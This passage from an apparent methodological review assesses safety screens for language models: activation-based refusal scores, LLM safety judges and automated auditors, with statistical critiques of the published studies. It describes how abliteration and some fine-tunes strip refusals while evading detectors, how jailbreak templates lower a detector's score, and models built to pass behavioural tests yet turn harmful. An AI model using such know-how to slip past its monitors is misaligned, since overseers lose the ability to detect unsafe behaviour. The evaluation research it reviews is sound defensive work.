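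Messenger counts the abliterated Gemma as caught too, but this is less convincing. Its average similarity across layers was 0.83 and its separation had changed by about 15%, both within the limits. At some layers the similarity dropped to 0.70, so whether the model fails depends on which layers the check uses. It is also unclear how often the second check would reject a harmless model. Messenger ran it on only one unmodified model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was bound to pass because it was compared with itself. Ordinary fine-tuning, say for customer service, could also turn the line, and nobody can set a sensible limit without knowing by how much. The check cannot be used on a model whose original is unknown.

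Neither check detects DarkIdol, a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that complied 97% of the time. Its separation was at least 4.01 at every layer tested, and Messenger found the direction of the line intact. Messenger suggests, without claiming to have verified it, that the fine-tuning changed how the model turns its internal state into words but not the state itself. Messenger concludes that this kind of change is undetectable from mid-layer activations.

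### Three other scores

Three more methods have been through the same kind of test: N-GLARE (Lin and colleagues), the refusal alignment score (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *RAS*), and a measure of danger recognition that *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) applies to six models.

| Score | Panel | Reference standard | Reported agreement | Threshold tested on held-out models? |
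|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMS (Messenger) | 14 models, 4 families | Refusal phrases in answers to 20 requests | r = −0.55 with compliance | Yes, but against category labels |
| N-GLARE (Lin and colleagues) | "Over 40" models, 36 of them listed | Average of 21 red-teaming protocols | Strong agreement in rank, shown in plots | No |
| RAS (Huang and colleagues) | 18 held-out models, 3 families | A judge's verdicts on harmful requests | r = 0.93 with non-compliance | No |
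| SafetyAUC (Prosvirnin and colleagues) | 6 models, 2 families | A grader's harm scores on 313 requests | Model-by-model comparison | No |

For **N-GLARE**, Lin and colleagues first map the region that a model's activations occupy in ordinary conversations. At each step of a new conversation they measure the angle between the direction in which the activations are moving and the direction that leads straight out of that region. They collect these angles for four kinds of conversation: benign ones (B), attempts to trick the model into helping with something harmful (J), the same attempts with an ideal refusal written in as the model's reply (R), and the harmful request put plainly (P). JSS(J, B) is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the angles in J and those in B, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The final score is:

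½ × [total JSS(J, B) / total JSS(P, B)] + ½ × [minimum JSS(J, R) / maximum JSS(J, R)]

The first ratio is high when a disguised request disturbs the model's activations as much as a plain one does. The second is high when disguised attacks stay distinct from ideal refusals throughout the conversation.

Lin and colleagues report that this score ranks models in much the same order as full red-teaming does, at under 1% of the cost. They measure agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. Agreement was closest within small groups of models and fell somewhat as the panel grew, but remained highly significant.

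The paper's appendix doesn't obviously support this. It lists two internal ratios and an overall safety score for each model. If those are the two ratios in the formula, their average has a τ of only about 0.1 with the overall safety score across the 35 models that have both ratios, which is not distinguishable from zero. Llama 3 8B Instruct has the lowest average and the third-best safety score. Lin and colleagues may have normalised the plotted values differently, so this does not refute the result, but somebody should resolve the discrepancy before relying on the ranking.

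The ranking also depends on which attack conversations are used. When Lin and colleagues swapped one collection for another, keeping the models and method the same, the average τ between the two rankings was 0.54, which means that about 23% of model pairs changed order.

**RAS** starts from a trusted reference, the official instruction-tuned release of a model family. Huang and colleagues find the direction that leads from harmless to harmful prompts in the reference's activations. They then give a related model 11 harmful prompts and 11 disguised versions, and measure how closely its activations point in that direction. The average cosine similarity is s, and the score depends on how far s has fallen below the reference's value:

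D = γ × (s_ref − s)/b

RAS = 100/(1 + e^(5(D − 0.75)))

Here b is the typical fall among that family's models that comply with at least 80% of harmful requests, and γ is a correction that makes families more comparable. Both come from a set of calibration models whose behaviour the researchers have already measured.

The results are much stronger than Messenger's. Across 18 models held out from calibration, RAS had a correlation of 0.934 with non-compliance and a Spearman correlation of 0.851, and it put 127 of 153 pairs of models (83%) in the right order. A model called "Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-abliterated-v3" appears in both the calibration and held-out sets. Huang and colleagues say that the two sets don't overlap, so these may be different uploads with the same name.

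Part of the 83% may reflect an easy contrast. Going by their names, 8 of the 18 models are abliterated or uncensored. If those eight all behaved worse than the other ten, a score that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would get about 76% of pairs right on average. The Gemma models show this most clearly. Three are ordinary fine-tunes and three have had their refusals removed, and RAS has a correlation of 0.994 with their behaviour. But it got 12 of the 15 pairs right, exactly the average for a score that only separates the two groups. For the Qwen models, which divide in the same way, RAS got 14 of 15, so it may do better there than just separating the groups.

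RAS does detect DarkIdol, which was one of the calibration models. The reference has an s of 0.238 and DarkIdol has −0.140, almost as low as the abliterated Llama. The formula therefore gives DarkIdol a score of about 25 out of 100. Contrary to Messenger's conclusion, mid-layer activations do carry some sign of what happened to DarkIdol, if one compares the model with its original in the right way.

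But RAS can also rank models in the wrong order. Another uncensored Llama among the calibration models complied with 94% of requests, and its score is about 68. A third complied with 63% and scores about 35. A company that rejected every model scoring below 50 would therefore accept the model that complied more often and reject the other. Better calibration cannot fix this, because the formula never changes the order of models within a family. The error occurs even though Huang and colleagues used these models to set the scale, so the formula should suit them well.

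A fixed cutoff on RAS would have other problems. The formula gives every reference model a score of 97.7, even though the Gemma and Qwen references complied with 23% and 24% of the harmful requests. Changing the 0.75 in the formula to other plausible values shifts scores by up to 20 points on average but does not change the ranking. Huang and colleagues therefore say that the score is not a probability of safety and propose using it to decide which models to examine first.

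RAS also requires initial testing that reduces the time it saves. Scoring a Llama model takes about 90 seconds, compared with 572 for the behavioural test, but evaluators must first run the behavioural test on the reference and calibration models. If those tests take the same time per model, RAS saves time only after 7 to 11 models in a family. It would save a lot of time for a developer checking hundreds of versions of one model, but not for a company choosing among a few downloaded models.

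**SafetyAUC**, the measure in *Silent Alarm*, relies on a recent technique for estimating, from the activations at each layer, which words a model is getting ready to use. Prosvirnin and colleagues drew up a fixed list of 170 words to do with refusal, risk and illegality. For each prompt they count how many of these are among the 100 likeliest words at each layer, just before the model starts to answer, and add up the counts to get a total T. They do this for 313 dangerous prompts and for 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. The score is the AUROC of this total:

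SafetyAUC = P(T_dangerous > T_harmless)

It describes how well one model tells prompts apart, not how well a screen would tell safe models from unsafe ones.

| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 4B, abliterated | 0.593 | 90.4% |

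The correlation between the two columns is −0.93, but this comes almost entirely from the abliterated model. Without that model it is −0.27, and Spearman's correlation for all six is only −0.37. The score clearly identifies a model that has lost its refusals, but it doesn't help distinguish the top four models, whose scores differ by 0.006 while their rates of harmful answers differ by a factor of 15.

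Prosvirnin and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because they want to measure whether a model recognises danger, and a model can recognise it and answer anyway. That is a reasonable aim, but a screen has to predict how the model will respond. They say themselves that their results don't justify any universal cutoff and that models that pass should go on to behavioural tests.

### Related models are not independent

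These papers calculate p-values and intervals as if each model were a separate piece of evidence, but many of the models are copies or close relatives of each other. Nine of Messenger's 14 models come from the Llama 3 series, and five of those are versions of Llama 3.1 8B. All 18 of Huang and colleagues' test models descend from three originals. Three of the six models in the *Silent Alarm* panel are versions of Qwen3 4B.

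Related models share most of their weights, so they tend to have similar scores and similar behaviour whether or not the score works. If Messenger's panel consisted of seven models and an exact duplicate of each, the correlation would still be −0.546, but with only seven real data points its p-value would be about 0.2, not 0.043. The actual panel lies somewhere between that case and fully independent models, and nobody has measured where. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't account for shared ancestry. The intervals for SafetyAUC are narrower still, but they come from resampling the prompts, so they reflect only how precisely the researchers measured these six models and can't be used to predict results for other models.

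Related models are also useful, because if an abliterated copy scores differently from its original, the size of the model and most of its training can't explain the difference. But it is misleading to pool such pairs and present the result as a correlation across models in general. Messenger's correlation comes mostly from the gap between the safe and unsafe groups. It is 0.04 within the six safe models and +0.66 within the eight unsafe ones, where models with wider separations complied more, perhaps because base models are bad at following any instruction, including harmful ones. Range restriction accounts for part of this, so the two numbers exaggerate the problem. Still, the panel provides no evidence that the scanner could help a company choose among the six models counted as safe, even though their compliance ranges from 5% to 57%.

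Without the abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol, Messenger's correlation would be −0.74. Testing two other models in their place would have given a much more encouraging result, and adding two more like DarkIdol might have left little or no correlation. The scanner's sensitivity in practice depends on how common such models are among the thousands on Hugging Face, which no one has counted.

The four studies also aren't fully independent replications of each other, because they share some models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, its abliterated copy and DarkIdol are in both Messenger's panel and Huang and colleagues' calibration set, and Gemma 2 9B is in three of the four studies.

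### Behaviour depends on who measures it

A panel study also needs a good measure of behaviour, and existing measures give different results. Messenger found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 57% of harmful requests, while Huang and colleagues found 10.6%. With 20 requests, a rate near one half is uncertain by about ±22 percentage points, too little to explain the difference. The two teams used different requests and graded the answers differently. Messenger's program counts an answer as a refusal only if it contains a familiar refusal phrase near the beginning, so a model that changes the subject or gives a useless reply may count as complying. Huang and colleagues had a judge decide whether the answer would help with the request.

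The two studies nearly agree on models without safety training. The abliterated Llama complied 93% of the time in both, and DarkIdol complied 97% of the time in one and 94% in the other. The choice of measure therefore mainly affects the safer models, which are the ones a company would choose between. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, is fairly safe by Huang and colleagues' figure but close to the cutoff by Messenger's.

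The model with extra safety training in *Silent Alarm* raises the same difficulty. The grader judged 34.5% of its answers harmful, seven times the rate of the model it came from. Prosvirnin and colleagues point out that its developers had rewarded it for offering a safe alternative instead of a flat refusal, and that the grader may have mistaken these longer answers for harmful instructions. Either the grader, used as the reference standard, was wrong and SafetyAUC's high score for the model was correct, or SafetyAUC missed a serious decline in safety. The numbers can't distinguish between these explanations, so people would need to read the answers.

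Compliance in Messenger's panel ranges from 5% to 100%, so the sampling error from using only 20 requests would reduce the overall correlation by about 3%. The error matters more when comparing models with similar compliance rates. Qwen 2.5 7B complied 38% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 57%, but a gap of that size would not be unusual between two equally safe models.

Even a perfect measure of behaviour records only what a model does as it stands. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models that matched their safe originals on behavioural tests and on a probe of their activations, yet gave harmful answers far more readily once the researchers disturbed their internal state. Each of these models would sit at almost the same point as its original on a plot of score against compliance, so a company that expects others to modify the model it releases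 needs a different kind of test.

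## Tests on known contrasts and against human raters

The panel studies could compare each score with a measure of behaviour, but often no such measure exists. For example, a Norwegian public office might want to run a language model on its own servers to answer citizens' questions. It would look for a Norwegian safety benchmark, a set of test cases with agreed labels. Gautam and colleagues searched for one and found that NorEval, a collection of 24 Norwegian datasets, has no safety component, and that a safety benchmark covering twelve languages leaves out Norwegian.

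The office can still test a score on a known contrast, such as a model and a copy with its safety training removed, by checking that the two get different scores. It can also have people, or a stronger judge, grade a sample of the same material and check that the score agrees with their grades. Both tests take far less work than building a benchmark, but a known contrast may be much larger than any difference the office will encounter, and human raters often disagree.

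### SimpleAudit and its three requirements

SimpleAudit's auditor plays the user by following a written scenario. The judge then grades the model under test, or *target*, from 0, the most severe failure, to 4, the safest result. With N scenarios and grades s₁ to s_N, the score is:

Score = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N)/(4N)

The tool also reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios graded 0, because a good average can hide a few severe failures.

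Gautam and colleagues tested the tool on original and abliterated versions of Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. The auditors and judges were also Qwen3.5 models, at least as large as the target and with up to 122 billion parameters. They ran every combination ten times on each of eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. The results had to meet the three requirements for instrumental validity from the first section.

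For *responsiveness*, the score had to separate the original models from the abliterated ones. With the largest Qwen model as both auditor and judge, the AUROC was 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00 for the three sizes. Across all combinations of the two largest auditors and judges, it ranged from 0.89 to 1.00.

These AUROCs compare runs, not models, so a value of 1.00 means that all ten runs of one original model scored higher than all ten runs of its abliterated copy. There were only three such pairs, all from one model family and all abliterated by the same maker. A score that had nothing to do with safety but reliably gave different models different values would still put all three pairs in the right order one time in eight. It would do so more often if abliteration also changed something else that affected the score, such as the length of the answers.

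Gautam and colleagues tested *target sensitivity* by comparing the influence of the target, the auditor and the judge using partial η². This is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. Partial η² was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge.

If we convert the three values to shares of the total variation, the target explains roughly 38%, the auditor 14% and the judge 12%, which leaves 36% unexplained. The target matters most, but changing the auditor or the judge also moves the score. The conversion is approximate because not every auditor and judge worked with every target. The original values need not add up to 1, so the target's 0.52 does not mean that it explains 52% of the variation.

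The office will be choosing among original models, so the results without the abliterated ones are more relevant to it. In those results, partial η² was 0.86 for the target, 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge. All three are higher because less variation is left unexplained. By the same conversion, the auditor and judge together account for about 80% as much variation as the target. Gautam and colleagues argue that most of the judge's effect cancels out in a comparison of two targets, because a harsh judge scores both harshly, but they did not measure how much. They found that the auditor's effect does not cancel out.

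To test reproducibility, Gautam and colleagues compared scores from fewer runs with the average of all ten. For the original models, a single run's score differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on average, and the average of nine runs differed by 0.9. They conclude that ten runs determine the score to within about one point.

I don't think the second number supports this, because the nine runs are all among the ten that make up the reference. Leaving out one run in ten moves the average by exactly one-ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, and 8.3 divided by 9 is about 0.9. The error would have fallen by the same factor however unstable the scores were.

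The variation between whole runs is a better guide. In a separate comparison of Borealis, a Norwegian model, with Google's Gemma 3, the scores of the 27-billion-parameter versions had a standard deviation of about 5 points from run to run, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Borealis scored 43.7 and Gemma 37.6, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 11 points. Borealis's lead is probably real on these 36 scenarios, but the interval does not include the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios.

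### Choosing the auditor and the judge

The strongest available auditor can be worse for comparing models than a weaker one, because it drives even fairly safe models to fail. With a 35-billion-weight judge, replacing an auditor of the same size with a 122-billion-weight one lowered the AUROC at every target size, from 0.97 to 0.89 for the smallest. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the differences between the original models almost disappeared. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend matching the auditor to the ability of the models under test and naming it alongside every score. This leaves the office, or a vendor, some room to pick an auditor that hides a difference. To address this, Gautam and colleagues suggest publishing the tool and scenarios so that others can repeat the audit with a stronger auditor.

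For judges, the main concern is missing severe failures. The smallest judge's 44% miss rate, mentioned earlier, used GPT-5 as the reference standard. The two largest Qwen models gave a mild grade or a pass to about 10% of the failures that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. When GPT-5 regraded failures it had rated that severely, it did the same 4% of the time, so about 4 of the 10 percentage points may be ordinary variation between runs. All these rates measure disagreement with GPT-5, and nobody checked whether people would agree with its verdicts. Gautam and colleagues list calibration against human judgement as future work.

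Under their rules, an office may report which target scored higher, which categories account for the difference, and whether the critical rates differ, provided everything else about the audit stayed the same. It may not claim that the results show legal compliance or that the scenarios cover every hazard. If it changes the auditor or judge, it has to repeat the three tests.

The comparison of Borealis with Gemma shows why a single number is not enough. The larger Borealis had a lower critical rate overall (15.3% against 22.8%), but in the scenarios about language its critical rate was 3.8 points higher than Gemma's, even though its average score there was slightly better. The better model overall scored only 43.7 out of 100.

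The biggest limitation is that the contrast covers only refusals. Abliteration removes them, so the test shows that the audit can detect missing refusals. It does not show that the audit would detect confident but wrong advice about benefits, which may be a more likely failure in a public office. The contrast is also extreme, which tends to make a test look more accurate than it would be on ordinary cases, as happens when a diagnostic test is evaluated only on very sick and very healthy patients (spectrum bias).

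### The same requirements applied to Petri

A set of requirements is of little use if every tool meets it, so Gautam and colleagues ran Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, on the same scenarios and models. Petri's judge grades each transcript on 38 dimensions. Anthropic intended the tool for discovering problems rather than producing a single safety score.

A dimension called "concerning" met all three requirements, with AUROCs of at least 0.99 throughout. "Unprompted bizarre behavior" was stable and depended heavily on the target (partial η² between 0.49 and 0.53) and hardly at all on the auditor or judge, but it did not reliably separate the original models from the abliterated ones. Its AUROCs for the three model sizes were 0.83, 0.39 and 0.54. It responded to the model's size rather than its safety. An evaluator who checked only that scores were repeatable and depended mainly on the target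 would have accepted it.

Another dimension, "admirable", failed because its scores depended at least as much on the judge as on the target. Thirteen of the 38 dimensions never registered anything. These would still pass a stability test perfectly, because their scores never changed.

A score that fails these requirements can therefore be rejected, but passing them is weaker evidence that a score is good. Someone who tries 38 dimensions and keeps whichever passes has 38 chances to get a pass by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the result for "concerning", which separated the models in all twelve combinations of auditor, judge and target size, but it could easily explain a dimension that only just passed.

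### A judge compared with clinicians

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, tested the same judge on known contrasts and against human raters. In their audit, a language model plays users with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action. The model held 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and the judge rated the chatbots from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

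The judge separated high-risk from low-risk material with a median AUROC of 0.98. To build this contrast, the researchers gave another model, Grok 4, the judge's description of each kind of risk and asked for one reply that would score 1 and one that would score 10. The test shows that the judge can identify clear examples of its own categories. It provides little evidence about how the judge handles replies that would score 4 or 6, or about whether the categories are the right ones.

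The researchers also asked 27 doctors to rate how concerning individual chatbot replies were. Across 488 ratings, the doctors' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's. That is much lower than 0.98, but the doctors' correlation with each other was lower still, at 0.41 on the 104 replies that at least two of them rated. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge was at least as reliable as an independent clinical judgement.

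A simple model helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose that each doctor's rating is the consensus, meaning the average that a very large group of doctors would give, plus a personal error, and that these errors are unrelated to each other and to the judge's errors. Then:

r(judge, one doctor) = r(judge, consensus) × √r(doctor, doctor)

The correlation between two doctors is 0.41, so a single doctor's correlation with the consensus would be the square root of 0.41, or about 0.64. Even a judge that matched the consensus perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only 0.64 with a single doctor. The observed 0.49 implies that the judge's correlation with the consensus is 0.49/0.64, or about 0.77. The judge can agree with doctors better than they agree with each other because its ratings are closer to the consensus than a single doctor's are.

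The estimated share of unsafe replies that a screen catches depends heavily on which human ratings we treat as the truth. Suppose we count the more concerning half of the replies as unsafe and convert the correlations to error rates as before. At a 5% false positive rate, the judge would catch about 21% of the unsafe replies if we treat a single doctor's rating as the truth, and about 46% if we use the consensus.

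These estimates are imprecise. With 104 replies, the 95% interval for the doctors' agreement runs from about 0.24 to 0.56, so the judge's correlation with the consensus could be from about 0.65 to 1. The assumption that errors are unrelated may also be false. If a warm tone makes both the doctors and the judge miss bad advice, they will agree even though both are wrong.

The researchers also chose replies evenly across the judge's ten score levels, which probably gives a higher correlation than ordinary chatbot replies would, since most of those might score low. The doctors saw each reply with only the user message before it, and none of the ten who reported a specialty named psychiatry. Psychiatrists who read the full conversations might have agreed more with each other, and perhaps with the judge. One psychiatrist, who co-wrote the study, did rate 270 whole conversations and agreed with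 the judge much more closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.73 (1 means the ratings match). But this was only one rater, who had helped design the audit.

Scores from two judge models made by different companies had a correlation of 0.91 on whole conversations, so the scores are not peculiar to one model. They could still be wrong, because language models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

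Weilnhammer and colleagues intend the audit for comparing chatbots, not for predicting what will happen to an individual user. This seems right to me, because each chatbot's average covers 90 conversations, so much of the random error in the judge's ratings cancels out. The averages still depend on which models play the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 for concerning behaviour with Anthropic's models in those roles and 1.9 with OpenAI's GPT-5, although it had the lowest score either way.

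A judge's scores can also correlate well with experts' scores when the judge is consistently too lenient. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, had four language models and three experts with psychiatric training rate 10,000 responses to people seeking mental health support. They calculated one intraclass correlation for consistency, which ignores any constant difference between raters, and another for absolute agreement, which counts it. If a judge always gives one point more than the experts, its consistency is perfect, but a filter that blocks responses scoring 2 or less would pass every response the experts gave a 2. The four judges systematically gave higher marks than the experts, so a threshold that experts chose on their own scale would be too lenient for these judges. The judges were also less reliable on safety than on how informative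 a response was.

### A test the judge could fail

*Beyond Omission* (Roy, 2026) set the pass marks for its automatic judge in advance, whereas researchers often measure a judge's agreement with people first and then call it good. The study compared answers in English, Bengali and a mixture of the two, and used GPT-5.4 to grade whether each answer contained the information that the task required. Before grading any real answers, the judge had to meet three thresholds against human graders. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, had to be at least 0.80. The judge also had to match the humans at least 90% of the time on critical pieces of information and every time on safety checks, which mostly looked for claims that contradicted the task or known facts.

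The judge easily met the thresholds for required information but failed on safety, getting only 25 of 30 checks right. Roy traced the failures to gaps in the judge's instructions, which did not say, for example, how serious a false claim had to be. Roy rewrote the instructions and tested the judge on 88 new examples. It failed on safety again, with 95 of 99 checks correct.

A human reviewer then looked again at the eight examples on which the judge and the human grades had differed. Roy had mixed them with twelve undisputed examples, so the reviewer did not know which were which. The reviewer kept every grade on the undisputed examples but changed six grades on the disputed ones, each time to match the judge. This brought the safety checks to 99 out of 99, and the judge passed.

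The changes may well have been correct, since the reviewer was consistent and could not see the judge's grades. But rechecking only the disagreements can hardly lower the measured agreement, and it cannot find mistakes that the reviewer and the judge share. Roy acknowledges this and gives 95 of 99 as the result before the changes.

A later check suggests that the lower figure was more accurate. A reviewer graded 60 of the study's real answers without seeing the judge's grades, and the two agreed on 93% of the checks for unsupported claims. For the Bengali answers, alpha was 0.77, below the 0.80 that Roy had required earlier. Correcting the errors found in this check changed the study's main estimates by at most 0.003, so the judge was good enough for comparing languages. Its errors would matter more to an office that wanted to block individual answers containing false claims.

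A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test has more checks. A judge that is right 95% of the time would make no errors on 30 checks about 21% of the time, but on 99 checks only about 0.6% of the time.

### How a judge's errors distort a failure rate

Judges often supply the failure rate that everything else is compared with, so it helps to know what their errors do to that rate. If the true failure rate is R, a judge flags some of the failures correctly and some of the safe responses by mistake. The rate it reports is:

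reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, measured the true positive rate (TPR, or sensitivity) and false positive rate (FPR) of seven safety judges on about 35,000 responses to disguised harmful requests in Chinese. TPR ranged from 23% to 64% and FPR from 3% to 69%. The table shows the calculated failure rates that three of these judges would report for models whose true failure rates are 1%, 10% and 20%.

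| Judge | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Reported if truth is 1% | Reported if truth is 10% | Reported if truth is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23% | 3% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 7.1% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 64% | 12% | 12.9% | 17.5% | 22.6% |
| PolyGuard | 43% | 69% | 68.6% | 66.3% | 63.8% |

If the office set a maximum failure rate of 10%, it would accept a model that fails 20% of the time if it relied on WildGuard, and reject one that fails 1% of the time if it relied on YuFeng-XGuard. PolyGuard would rank less safe models as safer, because on this material it flags safe responses more often than unsafe ones. The error rates are estimates, because four strong language models supplied most of the reference labels and experts checked only samples of them.

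The formula also implies that when we compare two models, the judge's false positive rate cancels, but the difference between them is multiplied by TPR − FPR. A true gap of 10 points would appear as 5 points with YuFeng-XGuard and as 2 with WildGuard, so the office would need many more responses to detect it. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for both models. If one model refuses bluntly and the other offers long, safe alternatives that the judge wrongly labels as help, the comparison will be biased towards the blunt one.

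Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, worked out how to correct for this when deciding whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. People label a small set of responses, the judge grades the same set, and the comparison gives estimates of TPR and FPR. The judge then grades a much larger set alone. The formula above converts the limit on the true failure rate, α, into a limit on the reported rate, α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α. The method then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, so that a model at or above the limit has only about a 5% chance of passing:

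pass mark = α′ − 1.645 × √[α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge graded, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of responses that people labelled unsafe and safe, respectively.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit on the true unsafe rate is 10%. People have labelled 50 responses unsafe and 450 safe, and the judge flagged 80% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. The judge then grades 10,000 more responses. The limit on the reported rate is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.10, or 12.5%. The margin is 1.9 points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 10.6% of the 10,000 responses, which corresponds to a true rate of about 7.5%.

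More than 90% of the uncertainty in this example comes from the 500 human labels, so having the judge grade another million responses would barely help. The office would do slightly better without the judge. If the 500 responses are a random sample, the human labels alone would let a model pass with a measured failure rate of up to 7.8%. A more accurate judge would help. If it caught 95% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 1% of safe ones, a model could pass with an estimated true failure rate of up to 8.9%, and the office would turn away fewer acceptable models. Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which a judge helps. They also found that prediction-powered inference, an existing family of methods, was usually better than their own method at recognising acceptable models, although it provides less information about the judge's errors.

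The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the large set as on the small one, but Yang and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. They compared plain harmful requests with disguised ones for seven judges and seven topics. In 45 of the 49 combinations, the judge disagreed with the reference labels more often on the disguised requests. An office that calibrated its judge on plain questions and then applied it to hostile users would be correcting with the wrong error rates. Moving to another language or sector raises the same problem.

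The method also treats the human labels as correct, which Feng and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful for subjective judgements about safety. At best it recovers the rate the raters would have reported. If the true failure rate is 1% and the raters catch every failure but wrongly mark 5% of safe responses as unsafe, the corrected rate will be about 6%. More labels from the same raters would not fix this. The office would need either to have several people rate the same responses and settle their disagreements, or to use an outcome that does not depend on opinion.

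### Rewording the policy

A safety judge usually works from a written policy that defines what counts as unsafe. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning should not change the verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this on records of AI agents carrying out tasks. They changed the policy's sentence structure, swapped words for synonyms, or moved the exceptions to the front, and three people had to agree that each rewrite meant the same as the original.

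They also ran each judge repeatedly on an identical policy, because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the input stays the same. GPT-5.4 mini gave different verdicts in 6.8% of these comparisons. After subtracting this baseline, the equivalent rewrites changed only another 1.1% of its verdicts, which is not statistically significant. Without the subtraction, it would have looked like one of the judges most sensitive to wording. The baseline-subtracted figure was 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.5% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

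Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on Claude and DeepSeek, changing 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond the baseline. Weng and colleagues report this as the maximum, though their results table lists 10.4% for Gemini with altered sentence structure. Gemini also often failed to return a readable verdict. Counting all of those failures as changed verdicts raises its figure from 7.6% to 26.6%.

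A judge could pass this test by ignoring the policy, so Weng and colleagues also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one. This changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe, as expected. A failure rate therefore means little unless the policy is published with it. The percentages would be smaller on ordinary material, because human labels also depended on the policy's strictness in half the cases in the main sample from this benchmark, compared with about 10% of the benchmark as a whole.

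The four judges that Weng and colleagues tested respond mostly to what the policy means and somewhat to how it is worded. Even for Gemini, the most fragile of them, the lenient policy changed more than four times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength. Rewording can still matter for a screen, since it switched 2.9% to 7.4% of cases between pass and fail.

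The evidence about stronger judges is more favorable than the paper suggests. Equivalent rewrites changed no more of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts than repeating the same policy did. Weng and colleagues still rate it "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts came from clear-cut cases with equivalent rewrites. But three of their five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, so if half of the cases were clear-cut, as in the main sample, 30% of random changes would fall into this category. DeepSeek's 43% is harder to explain by chance.

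Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that wording had little effect on scores. Their judge's scores under the original scoring rules and two paraphrases had an intraclass correlation of 0.96. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was a larger model than most of those in the other study. It also scored from 1 to 10 rather than giving yes-or-no verdicts. A small shift in scores barely affects the correlation, but the same shift can reverse a yes-or-no verdict on a borderline case.

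The most stable judge for one policy may not be the most stable for another. When Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to the most sensitive. An office would therefore have to run the test with its own policy rather than look up which judge did best, and repeat it whenever it changed the judge.

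## Experiments that separate what a score measures from what it is used to predict

The rewording test for judges also works for other safety scores. An experimenter changes one thing about a request, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the score responds as it should. A chat service that wants to block risky prompts before its model answers them needs to know which prompts will get a harmful answer, not just which prompts are harmful.

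### Harmful requests and successful ones

Luo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. They submitted each request once in plain form and once disguised with one of five fixed templates meant to get around safety training. Because the harmful and harmless requests went into the same templates, the presence of a template didn't indicate whether a request was harmful. Llama Guard 3 then judged whether the model's answers were harmful.

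The score they tested uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. They inserted a short marker at a fixed place before the user's text and measured the attention from the end of the prompt to the marker. The fixed place matters because a template shifts the words around it, and a score measured at a shifting position could change for that reason alone. A classifier trained on 2,000 prompts from another dataset turned the attention measurements into a score between 0 and 1. The model wrote all its answers without the marker.

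| | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| AUROC, harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC, successful against failed harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The disguises made harmful requests more dangerous and lowered their scores. We calculate from the paper's average effects that a disguise lowered the score of a harmful request by about 0.22 and raised that of a harmless one by about 0.03.

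The score still detected harmful intent fairly well. But when a disguised request that succeeded is compared with one that failed, the failed one has the higher score about 78% of the time. The AUROC is 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343), well below the 0.5 expected by chance. The disguises did not create this reversal, because the plain requests show it too, although only five of them succeeded.

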